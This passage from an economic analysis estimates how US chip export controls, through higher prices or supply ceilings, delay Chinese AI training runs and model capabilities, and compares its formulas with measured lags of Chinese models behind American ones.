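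China could not afford to match American computing at a wedge of 4. 丁 puts the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $725 billion. Buying the same amount at that wedge would cost $2.9 trillion, or about 15 per cent of China's annual GDP. But China could afford to pay for one laboratory. The servers for that training run would cost about $4 billion more in China than in the United States, which is less than half of the national AI fund.

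## From a higher price to later training runs or higher spending

A restricted buyer that pays the whole wedge can train its model on the same date as an unrestricted buyer. If it buys less compute instead, it reaches the same size of run later, once its own runs have grown enough. The delay depends on the size of the wedge, the elasticity of compute demand and how fast training runs are growing.

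### The delay formula

Suppose that a free buyer's largest run grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it uses e^(gt) times as much compute as today. On any date, the denied buyer's run is smaller by a factor of w^(−ε), from the quantity rule. It reaches the free buyer's present size after D years, when growth has made up for that factor:

w^(−ε) × e^(gD) = 1, so D = ε × ln(w) / g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so g is ln 5, or 1.61. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a buyer with half as much compute is 5.2 months behind, and one with a quarter as much is 10.3 months behind. Each cell of the table gives the delay, then the denied buyer's spending as a multiple of the free buyer's on the same date.

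| w | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none, 1.2 | 0.3 months, 1.2 | 0.7 months, 1.1 | 1.4 months, 1.0 |
| 1.4 | none, 1.4 | 0.5 months, 1.3 | 1.3 months, 1.2 | 2.5 months, 1.0 |
| 2 | none, 2.0 | 1.0 months, 1.7 | 2.6 months, 1.4 | 5.2 months, 1.0 |
| 4 | none, 4.0 | 2.1 months, 3.0 | 5.2 months, 2.0 | 10.3 months, 1.0 |

At a wedge of 4, roughly what December's asking prices for smuggled servers imply, a company with a fixed budget trains about ten months late. A company with an ε of 0.2 trains two months late and spends three times as much as a buyer not subject to the controls. At a wedge of 1.2, the company with a fixed budget trains only six weeks late. A company with an ε of 0 trains on time, and its spending is multiplied by the full wedge.

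The same trade-off holds even if ε is not constant. If the denied buyer spends S times as much as the free buyer, then w = S × e^(gD). Anthropic, for example, was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At a wedge of 4, the same compute would cost almost $160 billion. A Chinese rival that spent $100 billion, the most that ByteDance might spend on AI in 2027, would have an S of 2.5 and would be ln(4/2.5) / 1.61 years behind, or about three and a half months.

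A company facing a wedge of 4 pays more for the same model than a buyer free of the controls, even if both spend the same amount on any given date. The performance that a dollar buys rises by 49 per cent a year, so compute becomes 29 per cent cheaper during the company's delay of 10.3 months. The company then pays 4 × 0.71, or 2.8 times what that buyer paid for a run of the same size. It can afford this because AI budgets have grown during the delay.

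The delay is sensitive to g. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which puts the longest delay in the table between 9 and 12 months. At 4.5-fold growth it would be 11 months. Growth may also slow. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs would not make economic sense. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year and the longest delay would be 13 months.

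Epoch AI points out that a larger slowdown is possible if the leading laboratories end up using most of the world's AI chips, since their compute could then grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a wedge of 4 would cause an 18-month delay. The denied buyer would still have a quarter of the free buyer's compute, but would need longer to increase it fourfold.

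A constant wedge delays the buyer by a constant amount, but the delay grows every month if the wedge is rising. Suppose a company depends entirely on smuggled servers, spends a fixed share of its revenue on them and sees its wedge rise from 1.1 to 4.1 in a year, as happened to asking prices in 2026. If its compute would otherwise have grown fivefold, it grows by only 34 per cent. Few large companies depend on smugglers to that extent, and chips bought earlier keep working at their old cost, so the actual effect is more gradual.

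### Delay under a ceiling

If the buyer cannot get more compute at any price, the formula changes. Let the ceiling grow at a rate h that is lower than g, and start the clock on the day when the buyer's plans first reach it. After T years the buyer's largest run has grown by a factor of e^(hT). The free buyer passed that size after hT/g years, so the lag is

T − hT/g = T × (1 − h/g)

The lag lengthens by 1 − h/g years every year, and a bigger budget does not shorten it. The next table uses fivefold growth for the free buyer.

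| Yearly growth of the ceiling | Lag added each year | Lag after three years | Free buyer's run as a multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.5 months | 25 months | 31 |
| 2-fold | 6.8 months | 20 months | 16 |
| 3-fold | 3.8 months | 11 months | 4.6 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 months | 5 months | 2.0 |

If ε is 1, a wedge would have to reach 16 after three years to have as much effect as a ceiling that doubles every year.

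The 1.6-fold row matches the growth in compute available to Chinese companies in 2026, but one laboratory could take a growing share of that national total. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents three months, or 3.5 per cent of China's 4.6 million. If runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, a frontier run would now occupy about a third of China's chips, and frontier runs would need all of them within another year. Training for nine months instead of three would postpone that point by about a year.

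CSIS expects roughly this path. It thinks China can assemble enough chips from a patchwork of sources for now, but not once a single model needs millions. The date is very uncertain because no training run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known and the trend may have slowed.

The chips also have to be in well-connected sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in the world, has 1.5 million. The Huawei site's capacity is growing about 1.6-fold a year, so a developer confined to it would fall almost nine months further behind every year.

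Forecasts differ on whether the ceiling will keep growing so slowly. CFR expects China's shortage of AI chips to worsen because demand is growing exponentially. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production increases. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's overall lead would fall from a little over 200-fold to about 100-fold. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would have to grow about 3.7-fold a year to narrow the gap this much, and a ceiling set by Huawei would add only two months of lag a year. This estimate is optimistic for China because it leaves out the slower memory used in half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026.

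### From compute to capability

A laboratory that carries out a training run of a given size ten months late is not necessarily ten months behind in what its models can do.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's error from the compute used to train it. Typically, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small number. If α is 0.05, training with a quarter of the compute raises that part of the error by only 7 per cent. These diminishing returns make the difference between the two buyers' models on the same day look small, but they don't shorten the delay, because the free buyer's models of ten months ago were also only slightly worse by this measure.

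Algorithmic progress does shorten it. The compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and faster if, as Epoch AI notes, improvements made after the main training run count too. While the denied buyer waits, its runs get bigger and the run it needs gets smaller. If a is the rate of algorithmic progress (ln 3, or 1.10) and both buyers use the same algorithms, the delay in capability is

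D = ε × ln(w) / (g + a)

A wedge of 4 then delays a given capability by 6.1 months at an ε of 1, compared with 10.3 months for a training run of a given size. If American laboratories keep their methods secret and the denied buyer learns them six months late, the delay in capability rises to 8.6 months.

Secrets have tended to leak quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

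A denied buyer could also invent better algorithms than its rivals, though Epoch AI doubts that algorithmic innovation favours the buyer with less compute. Testing an idea at scale takes a lot of compute, some inventions save more on large runs than on small ones, and companies with many chips can copy published Chinese methods as easily as Chinese companies can copy theirs.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is more one-sided. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI's evidence on the savings is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not enough to cancel a tenfold gap.

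At a wedge of 4, a threefold saving would cut the delay in capability by almost five months, to little more than one month. In practice, a distiller has to wait for its rival to release the model and then needs perhaps three months for its own training run. If the rival keeps its strongest model private, the wait is longer. Distillation can therefore bring a denied buyer close to the frontier but not past it.

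Finally, a company with less compute can choose what to cut. As an invented example, suppose a free buyer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for its largest run, 60 for experiments and 30 for customers. A denied buyer with the same budget and a wedge of 2 has 50 units. It can still use 10 for its largest run and finish on time, but it then has only 40 for experiments and customers, compared with the free buyer's 90. This choice is plausible because MiniMax and Zhipu, like the American laboratories, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

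Running fewer experiments slows progress in algorithms, and the company has less money for the next run if it serves fewer customers. If its algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would fall another 0.8 months behind every year. Protecting the run can therefore turn a one-off delay into a growing one, even though the wedge is constant.

These delays can be expressed as differences in ability using time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR found that time horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model D months behind has a time horizon smaller by a factor of 2^(D/3.6). The table assumes an ε of 1, shared algorithms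 and no distillation.

| w | Delay in run size | Delay in capability | Free buyer's time horizon as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 3.3 |

The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests, so a laboratory six months behind would manage tasks of about 8 hours. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, gives a doubling time of about four months, which would lower the multiple at a wedge of 4 from 3.3 to 2.9. The same delay causes a larger gap in ability when progress is fast, so a seven-month lag is a bigger handicap in 2026 than in 2023.

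### Measured lags of Chinese models

The most quoted estimate is that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. Epoch AI calculated it from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and counted the time since the leading American model had last been at or below that score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023.

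More recent measurements are similar but vary with the model and the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the strongest Chinese and American models over time.

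In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 matched models that were two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing, even though CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. It chose its benchmarks before it had the results and kept some of them private so that developers couldn't train on them.

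In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

| Measurement | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
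| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The last row compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It is a rough stand-in for the Chinese lag because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI also gives this gap as 8 points on its index. The index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the average pace. This differs from the figure in the table because scores jump when a company releases a new model, so a lag counted in months depends on when those jumps occur.

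Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looks closer to American models on some tests than on others. Its benchmark results put it level with American models released one to seven weeks earlier, though scaling01 doubts that it had caught up. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on answers from Claude that covered programming and general knowledge but little cybersecurity. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

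*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This figure depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on a school mathematics benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 per cent on a private software benchmark where GPT-5.5 scored 78. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may also do worse on tasks unlike those in their training data, in which case public benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is.

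### Training compute and the predicted lag

If compute alone decided capability, Chinese models would be much further behind. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its index scores for some leading models up to the end of 2025. The figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
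| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

None of these Chinese models used as much training compute as GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier, yet all scored far higher than it. They were more than 30 months behind in training compute but about seven months behind in capability. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower, so compute doesn't fully explain the differences between American models either.

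Chinese training runs may have grown since then. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C and ran at 19 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, nearly as much as GPT-5's training. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips but to train on domestic ones, at a higher cost, when they can't get them. For runs of this size, this fits a model in which export controls raise the price of compute better than one in which they cap the amount available.

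Replacing w^ε in the formula with a measured ratio of compute gives the lag to expect if both countries use equally good algorithms.

| Comparison | Ratio of compute | Predicted lag in capability |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese shares of the world's high-end AI compute, 2025 | 5.3 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, 2025 | over 10 | over 10 months |
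| American and Chinese compute for AI training, 2026 | 16 | 12 months |

The shares in the first row, 74 and 14 per cent, come from a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, and the ratio of 16 is IFP's. The first prediction matches the measured lag, but probably by luck, because a national total is a poor guide to what any one laboratory can use. The other two predicted lags are too long. To be only seven months behind with a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would have to get twice as much out of each FLOP. With IFP's ratio and its measured lag of six and a half months, it would have to get almost four times as much. Distillation on the scale that Epoch AI considers plausible could explain either figure, but so could an equally large error in the compute estimates.

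### What Chinese laboratories say about shortages

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Statements about particular models are rarer and more useful. Tencent, which could afford to pay more, warned in November that a future model could take longer to develop. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei chips has already caused a delay, but the run followed pressure from Beijing to use those chips.

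Executives have reasons to exaggerate a chip shortage. Blaming a shortage for a late model is more comfortable than admitting a design mistake, and it supports requests for subsidies or for Washington to relax the rules. They also have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting to a shortage may lose them customers and investors. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written eight days after the November rule took effect, says the lag could reach nine months and blames both the controls and American laboratories' crackdown on distillation. If both tighten at once, researchers will not be able to tell from a longer lag in 2027 which of them caused it.

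### Why a lag alone cannot identify the effect of controls

A laboratory could be six months behind for any of these reasons:

- It faces a wedge of 4, has an ε of 1 and is otherwise equal to its rival.
- It faces no controls but has a quarter of its rival's budget.
- It has a tenth of its rival's compute, for whatever reason, and distillation makes each FLOP go 2.5 times as far.

Lifting the controls would close the first laboratory's gap but leave the second's unchanged. A laboratory with a wedge of 4 and an ε of 0 would have no lag, even though the controls would have quadrupled its costs. The absence of a lag therefore does not prove that controls have failed.

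The wedge was probably too small to explain most of the Chinese lag in 2025. Rented chips and Huawei's 910C had wedges of up to about 1.4, which at an ε of 1 would delay a given capability by up to a month and a half. A laboratory that had to train on Nvidia's H20, with a wedge of about 3, would have reached it five months late. But at that elasticity it would take a wedge of 10 to produce a tenfold gap in compute, so much of the gap must come from smaller budgets or limits on quantity. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names both export controls and limited capital as constraints on Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. The two are hard to separate, because investors may give less to a company they expect to have trouble buying chips.

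Epoch AI's index also provides no baseline for how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls, because it begins in January 2023, three months after the first ones. Within the period it covers, the timing does not seem to fit a simple effect of the controls on the lag. The lag was longest in early 2024, after a year in which Chinese companies could legally buy H800s at a wedge of little more than 1. It was shorter in 2026, while grey-market prices were rising fivefold. Distillation and the arrival of reasoning models probably shortened the lag in those years, and the models released in 2026 probably came from chips that companies had bought or rented before prices rose, so the figures are not good evidence that tighter controls help Chinese laboratories catch up.

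The November rule offers a better test, since it hit companies that rented chips abroad much harder than those that already trained on domestic chips. An economist could compare the two groups' compute, spending and release dates before and after the rule. The results will take time, because existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers without a licence until February 2027 and a large model takes months to train. The comparison will also be imperfect, because companies that lose their rented chips will try to buy domestic ones, which raises the price for the companies that already use them.
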